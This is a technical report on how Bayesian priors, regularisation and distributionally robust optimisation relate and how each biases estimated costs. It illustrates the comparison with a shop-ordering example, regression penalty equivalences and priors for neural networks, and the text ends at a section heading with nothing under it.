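# Bayesian priors, regularisation and distributionally robust optimisation under uncertainty about the training distribution: how they relate and how each biases the estimated cost

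## Background: the gap between the training sample and the distribution that matters

Many decisions, such as how much stock a shop orders or how a program sorts photographs, are based on a limited set of past observations but applied to new cases. Researchers in statistics, machine learning and operations research have three standard ways to handle the resulting uncertainty. Bayesian methods place a prior, a probability distribution chosen before seeing the data, on the possible distributions of the data and average over them. Regularisation adds a penalty to the cost measured on the observations. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision whose worst expected cost over a set of distributions is lowest. Each method produces a decision and a number, which people tend to read as a forecast of the decision's cost.

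### The problem all three methods address

A decision-maker chooses x, an uncertain outcome ξ follows, and the two together produce a cost h(x, ξ). If ξ has the probability distribution P0, the true distribution, then the best decision is the one that minimises the expected cost

v(x) = E[h(x, ξ)], with ξ distributed according to P0.

For a shop, x is the quantity to order, ξ is the demand, and h is the total loss from unsold goods and missed sales. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. For a classifier, ξ is a pair, such as an image and its correct label, x is the list of numerical parameters that determine how the classifier labels images, and h measures its mistakes. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors* that estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, as engineers do, is another instance of the same problem.

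Beale and Dantzig independently introduced the formula in 1955, under the name of stochastic programming (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*). The naive alternative is to replace ξ by its mean and solve an ordinary optimisation problem, but this goes wrong whenever deviations from the mean matter, as they do for a shop that loses more on a missed sale than on an unsold item.

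In practice nobody knows P0. The decision-maker has a training sample of n past outcomes, ξ₁ to ξₙ, which are independent draws from it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the empirical distribution, which gives each training point weight 1/n, in the place of P0 and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the sample:

minimise over x: vₙ(x) = (1/n) [h(x, ξ₁) + … + h(x, ξₙ)].

The same procedure goes by the name of sample average approximation in operations research.

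### Why the lowest training cost looks too good

Suppose a shop's daily demand is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30 units, and each unit ordered above or below demand costs 1. Ordering 20 is best, at an expected cost of (10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 6.67. A new owner does not know this and has seen demand on only two days. If demand was 30 on both, ERM leads to an order of 30 and a forecast cost of zero. If demand differed, every order between the two values has the same average cost on the sample, and the owner takes the midpoint. Over the nine equally likely pairs of days, the minimum training cost averages 4.44, while the expected cost of the owner's orders averages 8.15.

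The pattern is general, and the argument for it is short. Write x̂ for the decision that ERM picks and x₀ for the best decision under P0. On any sample, the minimum training cost is no higher than the training cost of x₀. Over repeated samples, the training cost of x₀ averages out to its true cost v(x₀). And v(x₀), being the lowest value v can take, is no higher than v(x̂). Hence

average of vₙ(x̂) ≤ v(x₀) ≤ average of v(x̂).

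Wang and Wang set out this chain, and Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive the gap between its two ends from Jensen's inequality. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021) gives a more intuitive explanation. A solution to the true problem must hedge against every outcome that could occur, while an ERM solution hedges only against those in the sample, which is easier.

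Kuhn and colleagues note that different communities call this problem the optimizer's curse, error maximisation, optimisation bias or overfitting. The names are not quite interchangeable. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish optimism about the best achievable cost from optimism about the cost of the chosen decision, and they tie overfitting to the latter. Optimism about the chosen decision is at least as probable, because that decision's true cost can never be lower than the best achievable cost.

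The problem involves three different costs. The true optimal cost, v(x₀), is the lowest expected cost that any decision can achieve under P0, which is 6.67 in the shop example. The true cost of the chosen decision, v(x̂), is what the owner will pay on average, and machine-learning researchers call it the testing loss. The cost estimate is the minimum value of the objective that a method minimises, which for ERM is the training loss.

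Papers define the bias of an estimated cost differently. *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* measures it against the true optimal cost, whereas Iyengar and colleagues measure it against the true cost of the chosen decision. In the shop example, ERM's estimate is 2.22 below the first cost and 3.70 below the second.

The shortfall can be large. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) compares the estimated cost of hospital schedules with their cost out of sample. For the plain stochastic model, the actual cost at the upper end of the distribution was more than double the estimate. Iyengar and colleagues found that the average cost on the sample was also too low for DRO portfolios of 40 assets chosen from 100 observations. Re-using the training data to evaluate a decision is enough to cause the problem, whichever method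 produced the decision.

ERM can still lead to a good decision when its cost estimate is poor. In newsvendor simulations, *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) reports ERM estimates that were too low, varied widely in small samples, and converged to the true optimal cost as data accumulated. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) calculates exactly how well ERM's orders perform in newsvendor problems for any sample size, and concludes that very limited data can support effective decisions.

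### Sampling error and distribution shift

We have so far assumed that tomorrow's demand comes from the same distribution, P0, as yesterday's. The only difficulty has been sampling error, the gap between the empirical distribution and P0, which shrinks as n grows.

Now suppose an office block opens next door and demand becomes 20, 30 or 40. Even with unlimited records from before the opening, the owner would still order 20 and expect an average cost of 6.67. The actual average cost would be 10, whereas ordering 30 would have kept it at 6.67. The distribution the owner faces in deployment is called the target distribution, and the difference between it and P0 is called distribution shift.

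Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, make the same distinction and add a third problem, contamination, where errors or outliers corrupt the data before anyone makes a decision. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) places contamination first, then sampling, then the shift between training and testing. Sampling error and shift come after the decision, so Blanchet and colleagues pair them with pessimism, a minimum over decisions of a maximum over distributions. Contamination calls for almost the opposite approach. It comes before the decision, so the statistician can try to undo the damage, which leads to a minimum over both decisions and distributions. This report compares priors, penalties and worst cases on clean data, so it does not discuss contamination further.

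The different role of n shows up clearly in a bound that Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove for ERM. They bound the excess cost of ERM's decision in the target environment, meaning its expected cost there minus the lowest cost attainable there. The bound has three parts:

- the Wasserstein distance between the true and target distributions (the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other), multiplied by the most that h can change per unit of change in ξ;
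- the difference between the optimal costs in the two environments;
- a statistical term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Only the last part contains n. With an enormous sample, the first two remain exactly as they were.

Much of the literature that compares the three treatments is about sampling error, even when its terms suggest distribution shift. Wang and Wang write of "distributional uncertainty" and of mismatch between distributions, but in their data-driven setting the mismatch is between the empirical distribution and P0, and they attribute it to scarce data. DRO theory has a similar focus. Li and colleagues observe that most existing guarantees require the set of distributions to shrink to nothing as n grows. A set that shrinks towards P0 will eventually exclude any target distribution a fixed distance away, so such a guarantee applies to overfitting but not to the owner with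 the new office block next door.

Authors often introduce distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as protection against distribution shift. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) presents it as a response to predictors losing accuracy when the distribution changes. The paper also notes that a set of distributions large enough to cover the relevant shifts may include changes that could never happen, while a smaller set may omit some that could. Any claim that a method is "robust" therefore needs checking to see which two distributions are compared in the theorem behind it.

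A Bayesian usually assumes a likelihood, a formula for how the data arise given some unknown parameters, and learns the parameters from the data. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that once learning has removed the uncertainty about the parameters, the expected cost becomes insensitive to errors in the beliefs about them but remains sensitive to errors in the likelihood. More data will not remove this remaining sensitivity, just as it will not remove distribution shift. A wrong likelihood differs from distribution shift because the error is present even if the world does not change.

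### The three treatments

The Bayesian method starts from a prior Q over candidate distributions P and minimises the cost averaged over all of them:

minimise over x: the average, over P drawn from Q, of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

Here E_P is the expectation when ξ follows P. Wang and Wang show that, under mild conditions, this double average equals the expected cost under a single distribution. The prior in effect replaces the empirical distribution with another, and the decision may improve if the new one is closer to P0.

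Regularisation keeps the empirical distribution and changes the objective:

minimise over x: vₙ(x) + λ f(x).

The regulariser f(x) usually measures the size of x, and the strength λ ≥ 0 sets its weight. The penalty discourages decisions that do well only because of chance features of the sample.

DRO replaces the average over distributions with a maximum over an ambiguity set C, the set of distributions to guard against:

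minimise over x: the maximum, over P in C, of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea of DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. They place DRO between stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution, and robust optimisation, which uses no probabilities and optimises for the worst single outcome. In most current work, the set C is a ball containing every distribution within a given radius of the empirical one.

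Economists have long distinguished between a prior and a worst case. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people choose between betting on an urn whose mix of colours they know and one whose mix they do not. Many prefer the known urn even when the other's odds could be as good or better. A Bayesian would assign probabilities to the possible mixes and treat the second urn as another gamble, whereas the worst-case rule uses no such probabilities. Despite this difference, Bayesian priors, regularisation and distributionally robust optimisation are equivalent under certain conditions.

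The shop example shows how a prior, a penalty and an ambiguity set can each affect the three costs. The owner still has two days of records. For the prior, the owner guesses that demand is always 20 and gives this guess the weight of one extra day of data. The penalty is half the distance between the order and 20. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius 5, so it contains every distribution of demand reachable by moving the observed demands by at most 5 units on average.

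| Method | Average cost estimate | Average true cost of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.44 | 8.15 |
| Prior | 3.70 | 7.41 |
| Penalty | 5.56 | 7.41 |
| DRO | 9.44 | 8.15 |

The true optimal cost is 6.67 throughout. The prior leads to better orders than ERM but a worse cost estimate, because adding an imaginary day of perfectly typical demand makes the sample look less variable than it is. The penalty leads to exactly the same orders as the prior but a different cost estimate. DRO gives the owner a more cautious budget without changing the orders. Moving demand by 5 units on average can raise the expected cost by 5 whatever the order is, so the estimated cost of every order rises by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

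These figures depend heavily on the set-up. The guess of 20 was lucky. With a guess of 40, the prior would have led to orders costing 8.89 on average, worse than ERM. In many other problems DRO does change the decision, sometimes for the better. But Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) stress in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* that DRO is not guaranteed to beat ERM on new data. They prove that some model always can if one also considers choosing for the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. These optimistic decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model than those of ERM or DRO.

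## Writing the three methods down and translating between them

In the shop example, the prior and the penalty led to identical orders because one objective was a multiple of the other. Similarly, some DRO problems are penalised ERM problems, and some penalised fits are the most probable answer under a prior. These translations let us apply an algorithm or theorem for one method to another.

Two methods can be equivalent in the sense that they choose the same decision, or in the stronger sense that they also assign the same cost to every decision. Adding a constant to an objective, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes the estimated cost but not the best decision.

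### A prior on the parameters of a model

The most familiar translation comes from linear regression. Each observation ξᵢ consists of an input vector zᵢ and an output yᵢ, the decision x is a vector of coefficients, and the prediction is x·zᵢ. Suppose that each output equals x·zᵢ plus normally distributed noise with variance s², and that a Bayesian gives each coefficient an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance t². Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution of the coefficients given the data. Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

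Σᵢ (yᵢ − x·zᵢ)² / (2s²) + ‖x‖₂² / (2t²),

where ‖x‖₂² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Multiplying by 2s²/n gives

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − x·zᵢ)² + (s² / (n t²)) ‖x‖₂².

This is ridge regression with penalty strength λ = s²/(n t²). The coefficients that minimise the penalised loss are the mode of the posterior, its most probable value. With a noise variance of 4 and a prior variance of 1, λ is 0.04 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 400.

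A Laplace prior has a density proportional to exp(−|xⱼ|/b) for each coefficient, with a sharp peak at zero. The same steps lead to the penalty (2s²/(n b)) ‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This penalty gives the lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero.

Both results concern only the mode of the posterior. A Bayesian who wants the lowest expected cost averages over the whole posterior, and the mean can be quite different from the mode. For example, suppose a single coefficient has a least-squares estimate of 0.8, with a sampling variance of 1, and a Laplace prior with b = 1. The lasso estimate is exactly zero, but the posterior mean is 0.39. The posterior mean is the best single estimate under squared error, so someone who believed the Laplace prior would not use the lasso. Ridge regression doesn't have this problem because the mode and mean of a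 normal distribution are the same.

The training cost must also be a negative log-likelihood, up to scale, a condition that is easy to overlook outside statistics. Squared error qualifies if the noise is normal, but the cost of a hospital's overtime is usually unrelated to how probable the data are. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, add that the priors used to interpret penalties this way are still somewhat arbitrary, and they offer DRO as a better justification for the same penalties.

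### A prior on the distribution of the data

A Bayesian can instead place the prior on the distribution of the data. The usual choice is a Dirichlet process prior, which has two ingredients: a guessed distribution G and a weight α for trust in it. (Choosing them well is a separate problem.) The prior treats G as if it were a record of α earlier observations. Suppose G gives probability g to some event, such as demand above 25, and k of the n actual observations fall in that event. The updated average of its probability is then (αg + k)/(α + n). Applying this to every event gives the average distribution after seeing the data:

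α/(α+n) · G + n/(α+n) · (empirical distribution).

As Wang and Wang showed, the Bayesian double average equals the expected cost under this single distribution. The objective is therefore

α/(α+n) · E_G[h(x, ξ)] + n/(α+n) · vₙ(x).

Dividing by n/(α+n), which does not depend on x, turns it into

vₙ(x) + (α/n) · E_G[h(x, ξ)].

This is penalised ERM. The regulariser f(x) is the expected cost of x under the guess, and its strength is α/n.

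In the shop, the guess was a demand of exactly 20, with α = 1 and n = 2, so the penalty was half the distance between the order and 20. Both methods choose the same order, but the prior's cost estimate is always two thirds of the penalty's, because the division removed a factor of n/(α+n) = 2/3. If demand is 30 on both days, both methods order 30, but the estimated cost is 3.33 with the prior and 5 with the penalty.

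Wang and Wang consider a guess in which inputs and output have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. The expected squared error under this guess is ‖x‖₂² + 1, so the Bayesian fit is again a ridge fit, with strength α/n. The normal prior on the coefficients gave a strength of s²/(n t²), so the two fits coincide when α = s²/t². With the variances used above, the normal prior has the same effect as adding four imaginary observations of unrelated noise. If the guess includes a correlation between inputs and output, the penalty pulls the coefficients towards the values implied by the guess instead of towards zero.

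Wang and Wang extend the formula to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as rotated photographs. The altered copies serve as G. In linear regression, for example, an engineer might add random noise of variance τ² to every input and give the originals and the noisy copies equal total weight. Averaging over the noise then gives ridge regression with strength τ²/2. Because this G is built from the training data, it is not strictly a prior.

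### Is every penalty a prior?

Wang and Wang also argue in the other direction, that any regularised ERM method is equivalent to a Bayesian one. Their theorem has a condition. For the regulariser f, there must be a distribution G such that

f(x) = E_G[h(x, ξ)] for every x.

They call this condition "not restrictive". It is in fact quite restrictive.

Sometimes a suitable G exists. Suppose the shop can order between 0 and 40 units and the owner penalises the squared distance from 20. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40, the expected cost of ordering x is (x − 20)²/40 + 10. The penalty (x − 20)²/40 therefore differs from a Bayesian expected cost only by the constant 10, which doesn't affect the order.

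With squared error, no guessed distribution G reproduces the lasso penalty. The expected squared error under any G, if finite, is a quadratic function of the coefficients. The lasso penalty ‖x‖₁ has a corner at zero, so it is not quadratic, even after rescaling or adding a constant. The lasso is one of the two standard penalties that Wang and Wang mention when they introduce the result.

Their way round this is to let the guess depend on x. For outcomes in a bounded region, they propose a uniform distribution with density

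f(x) / ∫ h(x, ξ) dξ.

For a given x, this is the same number everywhere in the region. It is a probability density only if that number is one divided by the region's volume, which happens only if f(x) was already the average cost over the region. In that case the construction adds nothing. For unbounded outcomes, the suggested density does integrate to one if suitable design functions exist, but it also changes with x.

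A Bayesian compares all decisions against the same beliefs, so a belief about demand that changes with the order being considered is hardly a prior. If the guess may vary with the decision, almost any objective can pass as Bayesian, and we learn very little from the theorem. A narrower result still holds and is useful: a Dirichlet process prior always produces a penalised ERM problem, and a penalised ERM problem comes from such a prior when its penalty is an expected cost under one fixed distribution. The lasso still has its other Bayesian interpretation, as the mode under a Laplace prior.

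Wang and Wang acknowledge that other priors on the data distribution need not lead to a penalty. For example, someone who assumes that demand is normal and learns its mean gets a smooth bell curve. The empirical distribution is not a component of that curve, so there is no natural way to split the objective into a training cost and a fixed penalty.

### Moving the data: Wasserstein DRO

A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains the distributions we can get by moving the observations by at most ε on average, so the worst-case cost depends on how fast the cost can rise as an observation moves.

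Absolute-loss regression, with h = |yᵢ − x·zᵢ|, gives the cleanest case. Suppose that inputs can move anywhere but outputs cannot move at all. Shifting an input by a vector d changes the prediction by x·d, which is at most ‖x‖₂‖d‖₂ in size. So the loss on that observation rises by at most ‖x‖₂‖d‖₂, and the average loss by at most ε‖x‖₂. To reach this limit, shift every input by ε along the direction of x, forwards or backwards, whichever makes its error larger. Hence

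worst-case cost = vₙ(x) + ε ‖x‖₂.

The equality holds for every x and every radius, so DRO and the penalised problem give the same cost estimate as well as the same decision. The choice of distance determines the penalty. For example, measuring a move by the largest change in any single input replaces ‖x‖₂ with the lasso's ‖x‖₁. For coefficients of 3 and 4 and a radius of 0.1, the worst case adds 0.5 to the training cost with ‖x‖₂ and 0.7 with ‖x‖₁.

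Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with a convex loss of bounded slope. The penalty's strength is the radius ε times the steepest slope of the loss, so the same radius can give different penalties for different losses. In quantile regression, where the loss is τ per unit of error in one direction and 1 − τ in the other, the strength is ε times the larger of τ and 1 − τ.

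They also point out that the exact match for ordinary norm penalties requires outputs that cannot move, which amounts to pretending that every future output has already occurred in the training data. If outputs can move as freely as inputs, the penalty becomes the norm of the longer vector (x, −1). In the numerical example, this raises the addition with the Euclidean measure only from 0.5 to 0.51, but the difference matters more when the coefficients are small and most of the uncertainty is in the outputs.

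Squared error needs a different ball. Its slope has no upper limit, and moving a small share γ of the probability a distance ε/γ adds roughly ε²‖x‖₂²/γ to the cost. As γ shrinks, the worst case grows without bound. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, avoid this by charging each move the square of its length and limiting the average charge to δ. They obtain

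worst-case mean squared error = (√MSEₙ(x) + √δ ‖x‖)²,

where MSEₙ(x) is the mean squared error on the training sample and outputs again stay fixed.

This follows from the triangle inequality. The moves change the errors by amounts whose root mean square is at most √δ ‖x‖, so the root mean square of the new errors is at most that of the old errors plus √δ ‖x‖. Equality holds when each change is proportional to the existing error, so the worst case moves badly fitted observations furthest.

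Because squaring preserves order among positive numbers, the DRO decision minimises √MSEₙ(x) + √δ ‖x‖. With the norm ‖x‖₁, this is the square-root lasso. Suppose that at the solution the root mean squared error is 2 and ‖x‖₁ is 3, with δ = 0.01. The square-root lasso's objective is then 2.3, while the DRO cost estimate is 2.3² = 5.29. The same coefficients solve the ordinary lasso with a strength of 2√δ times the root mean squared error, here 0.4. A fixed radius therefore corresponds to a lasso strength that depends on how well the model fits.

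Blanchet and colleagues also find exact penalties for two common classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines. For both, the robust objective equals the average training loss plus the radius times a norm of the coefficients, provided that labels cannot move. This assumption seems more natural for classification than for regression, since a label such as "cat" cannot shift slightly.

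The link between robustness and regularisation was known before Wasserstein DRO. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret with the first such result, which connects least squares with bounded errors in the data to a ridge-type penalty. Xu and colleagues later found one for the lasso. This earlier work perturbed the data points by set amounts. Blanchet and colleagues argue that measuring the distance between whole distributions instead makes it possible to base the radius on statistical theory.

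### Bounded outcomes and non-convex costs

The exact penalties apply only when the observations can be moved far enough. Suppose the shop's owner has seen demands of 10 and 30 and uses a Wasserstein ball of radius 5. If demand has no upper limit, every order from 10 to 30 has the same worst-case cost of 15, which is the training cost of 10 plus the radius.

Now suppose that demand is certain to lie between 10 and 30. With an order of 20, the two observations are already at the values that give the highest cost, so the worst-case cost is 10. It is 12.5 with an order of 15 and still 15 with an order of 10. An order of 20 is now strictly best under DRO, a ranking that adding a constant to the cost could not produce.

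When the cost is convex and outcomes are limited to a range, the training cost plus the penalty is in general an upper bound on the worst case. Wang and Wang state that the two are equal when the cost is convex in ξ and outcomes can take any value. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues solve the limited-range problem for piecewise linear losses, but this requires a larger optimisation problem with extra variables for each observation.

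Convexity matters because a convex cost that is steep somewhere stays at least as steep further out in that direction. An opponent can therefore exploit the steepest slope by moving a little probability a long way. A non-convex cost may flatten out. If insurance caps the shop's loss at 10, for example, the cost still rises by up to 1 per unit of demand. With demand of 20 on both days, an order of 20 and a radius of 15, the penalised formula then gives 15, although the true worst case cannot exceed 10.

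For neural networks, which are typically non-convex in their inputs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues offer a penalised problem only as an approximation to DRO. The penalty may still help in practice, but the minimum of the penalised problem is no longer the DRO cost estimate, and the two methods may choose different parameters.

### Reweighting the data: phi-divergence DRO

A phi-divergence compares two distributions by the ratio of their probabilities. For a distribution that gives weight pᵢ to observation i of n, its divergence from the empirical distribution is the average of φ(n pᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses φ(t) = t log t. A phi-divergence ball around the empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the sample. If the shop's owner has only two observations, both a demand of 30, every reweighting puts all the probability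 on 30, so the cost estimate for an order of 30 stays at zero whatever the radius.

For a small radius e, the worst case is approximately

mean cost + √(2e/φ″(1)) × standard deviation of the cost,

where both statistics come from the training sample and φ″(1) is the second derivative of φ at 1. To see why, write each weight as (1 + uᵢ)/n, where the uᵢ average zero. For small changes, φ(1 + uᵢ) is close to φ′(1)uᵢ + φ″(1)uᵢ²/2. The linear terms cancel in the average, so the radius limits the standard deviation of the uᵢ to about √(2e/φ″(1)). The increase in expected cost is the average of uᵢ times the cost of observation i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The maximum occurs when uᵢ is proportional to the amount by which the cost exceeds its mean.

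For Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ″(1) = 1. If a decision's cost has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and the radius is 0.005, the worst-case expected cost is about 2 + √(2 × 0.005) × 3 = 2.3.

In their 2026 paper on Bayesian DRO, Gotoh and colleagues state that the error in this approximation is of smaller order than √e. This describes the error as the radius approaches zero and doesn't bound it at any particular radius. Suppose that nine tenths of the observations cost 1 and one tenth cost 11, which also gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. The exact Kullback–Leibler worst case compares with the formula as follows.

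| Radius e | Formula | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 5.95 |
| 8 | 14.00 | 11.00 |

At a radius of 0.5, the formula gives a value that is too low. At a radius of 8, it gives a value above the largest observed cost, which no reweighted average of the observations can exceed.

Two sets of coefficients of equal size receive the same norm penalty, but the standard deviation penalty is larger for the one with more variable costs. In the shop, after demands of 10 and 30, an order of 20 costs 10 on both days, while an order of 15 costs 5 on one day and 15 on the other. Both average 10. With e = 0.005, the formula leaves the first at 10 and raises the second to 10.5, so it favours the order midway between the two demands without any limit on demand.

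### Worst cases and priors together

*Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* (2023) presents a prior and a worst case as two ways of choosing one distribution from the set C. With a prior, the chosen distribution is the average of the candidates. With DRO it is, under mild conditions, a distribution under which the DRO decision is optimal and its expected cost equals the DRO estimate. If demand was 30 on both of two observed days and the radius is 5, DRO orders 30 and estimates a cost of 5. ERM would give the same order and estimate if demand had been 25 on one day and 35 on the other. A Dirichlet process prior could not produce that distribution, because it always leaves a share n/(α+n) of the probability on the observed value of 30. The paper's Bayesian distributionally robust (BDR) model takes a weighted average of the DRO cost and the ERM cost.

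Gotoh and colleagues instead apply DRO to a Bayesian model, placing one phi-divergence ball around the posterior for the model's parameters and another around the likelihood. When both radii are small, the worst case is approximately the Bayesian expected cost plus two penalties. The first is proportional to the standard deviation of the expected cost across parameter values, and the second to the average standard deviation of the cost once the parameters are known.

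Suppose a market has two equally probable states with expected costs of 1 and 3, and costs within each state have a standard deviation of 2. With Kullback–Leibler balls of radius 0.005 around the state probabilities and around each state's cost distribution, the worst-case expected cost is about 2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 2.3. Once the data reveal the state, only the 0.2 penalty remains.

A penalty can also imply a worst case when the learner chooses its decision at random. For example, the regression posterior from earlier is the distribution over coefficients that minimises the average training cost plus 2s²/n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, studies penalties of this form, but with the learner's average behaviour across samples as the reference instead of a prior. Adding such a penalty is equivalent, by a standard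 duality argument, to facing an opponent who can alter the loss of each decision but is penalised for doing so.

In a small example, two decisions have losses of 1 and 3 and equal reference probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler penalty has weight 1. The learner picks the decision with the lower loss with probability 0.88. Its average loss is 1.24 and the penalty is 0.33, a total of 1.57. The opponent responds best by raising the lower loss by 0.57 and reducing the higher one by 1.43. Both losses are then 1.57, so the learner has no reason to change its probabilities.

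This opponent changes the losses of decisions directly, whereas the opponent in DRO changes the distribution of the data. Ortega treats the gap between training cost and true cost as one such change in the losses. The learner is protected if the gap falls within the class of changes implied by the learner's penalty. Outside that class, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

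## Choosing a prior

Averaging over candidate distributions requires deciding which unknowns the prior covers, where to centre it and how much weight to give it against the data. In the shop example, the prior covered the whole distribution of demand, was centred on exactly 20 units and had the weight of one day's records. The owner had no strong reason for any of these choices, and real users often have none either.

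### Parameters or whole distributions

A prior on parameters requires a model of the data. The owner could assume that demand follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common, and place a prior on its mean. The owner then has only one number to estimate, so even a few days of records are informative. But if demand is not exponential, more records will not correct that assumption. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2023) proves that the posterior concentrates on whichever member of the assumed family has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

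A Dirichlet process prior is a prior over whole distributions, so the owner doesn't have to assume a particular shape. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out another advantage, which is that the decision x no longer has to be a parameter of some process that generates the data. It can be an order quantity or the weights of a neural network, and the cost can take any form.

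The drawback of a Dirichlet process prior is slower learning. Recorded demands of 29 and 31 units do not raise the probability of 30, because the prior does not link the probabilities of nearby demands. A model with a smooth probability curve does link them.

### Centre and weight

The weight α expresses how close the owner expects the true probabilities to be to the guessed ones. If the guessed distribution gives an event probability g, then the prior for the event's true probability has mean g and variance g(1 − g)/(1 + α). For example, if the guessed probability of demand above 25 units is 0.3, the prior standard deviation is 0.32 with α = 1 and 0.10 with α = 20. A weight nearer 20 than 1 therefore suits an owner who would be very surprised by a true probability of 0.6.

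Translating a belief into a weight is easier than knowing whether the belief deserves it. Suppose for a moment that the shop's cost is the squared difference between order and demand, so that the ideal order is the mean demand. If demand has variance s² and the guessed mean is wrong by b, the average squared distance between the chosen order and the ideal one is

(α²b² + n s²) / (α + n)².

This is lowest at α = s²/b², whatever the sample size. The shop's demand has a variance of 66.7, so the best weight for a guess of 25 units, which is wrong by 5, is 2.7 days. For a guess of 40, it is 0.17 of a day. The owner would need to know the size of the error, b, to set α correctly, but if they also knew its direction, they could correct the guess instead.

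In Bariletto and Ho's analysis, the harm the guess can do depends on the gap between the expected costs under the guess and the true ones, multiplied by α/(α + n). A guess with the wrong shape therefore does little harm if it gives every order roughly the right cost. On real data, they choose α by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one that works best on held-out records. This is sensible, but a weight chosen that way no longer expresses anyone's belief.

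### Having nothing to encode

Shapiro and colleagues note that people without prior knowledge often use an "uninformative" prior. A natural candidate is a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly, but the result depends on which parameter it is uniform over. Say the owner knows only that mean demand lies between 10 and 40 units. A uniform prior on the mean gives a probability of one third that the mean is below 20. Statisticians also describe an exponential distribution by its rate, which is one divided by the mean and here lies between 0.025 and 0.1. A uniform prior on the rate gives the same event a probability of two thirds, even though the owner's knowledge is the same in both cases.

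The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued that a model used only once has no true prior, because its parameter does not come from a wider set of problems. Yuling Yao, writing on Gelman's blog, suggests that this need not matter. People use the lasso because it keeps predictions stable when the data change slightly, not because they believe that coefficients follow a Laplace distribution. On this view, the best prior is the one that provides the right amount of stability.

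I think this is a fair description of practice, but it replaces one difficult choice with another. Instead of saying what the coefficients are probably like, the user has to say how large a change in the data to guard against. That is the same problem as choosing the radius of an ambiguity set.

### Priors on neural network weights

Nobody has an opinion about the individual weights of a neural network, as a shop owner can about demand, so the usual choice is an independent normal prior with mean zero for every weight. This prior can have surprising consequences for predictions even in the smallest case.

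*On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a network that multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, so the slope of its predictions is β = w₁w₂. With normal priors of variance 1 on the weights, the penalty is (w₁² + w₂²)/2. For a given slope, the smallest possible penalty is |β|, which occurs when the two weights are equal in size. A ridge penalty on the weights therefore works as a lasso penalty on the slope, and the most probable network may have a slope of exactly zero even if the normal prior was chosen to avoid this.

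*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the difficulty with large networks to their great surplus of weights, which obscures how the distribution of the weights relates to the data. One limiting case is well understood. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) recounts Radford Neal's proof that the output of a network with one hidden layer and independent normal weights approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs are jointly normal. Neal's result made wide networks easier to analyse and also exposed limitations of normal priors.

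Some researchers prefer to start from a prior over functions. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) chooses the weight priors and the network's activation functions together so that its predictions follow a desired Gaussian process. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains a separate network to approximate such a process and adds its output to the main network's. Starting from functions lets users draw on beliefs they may already have. A chemist, for example, may well have beliefs about how smoothly a molecule's properties vary with its structure.

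The surplus of weights also affects what can be learned from the data. Kobialka and colleagues show that, in a local approximation, the posterior keeps the prior's variance along every direction in which changing the weights leaves the training predictions unchanged. They drew up to 10 million posterior samples for a single network and found that many individual weights had almost the same distribution after training as before. The data still affected the posterior, because the weights were correlated in complicated ways. In a linear network with 100 hidden units and a fitted slope of 1, for instance, the covariance between a unit's two weights is only 0.01, yet together the units reproduce the slope.

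Kobialka and colleagues are fairly optimistic and recommend normal priors with equal variances because these priors treat interchangeable units alike. But a direction that does not affect the training predictions may still affect predictions on new inputs.

### The 2021 finding on distribution shift

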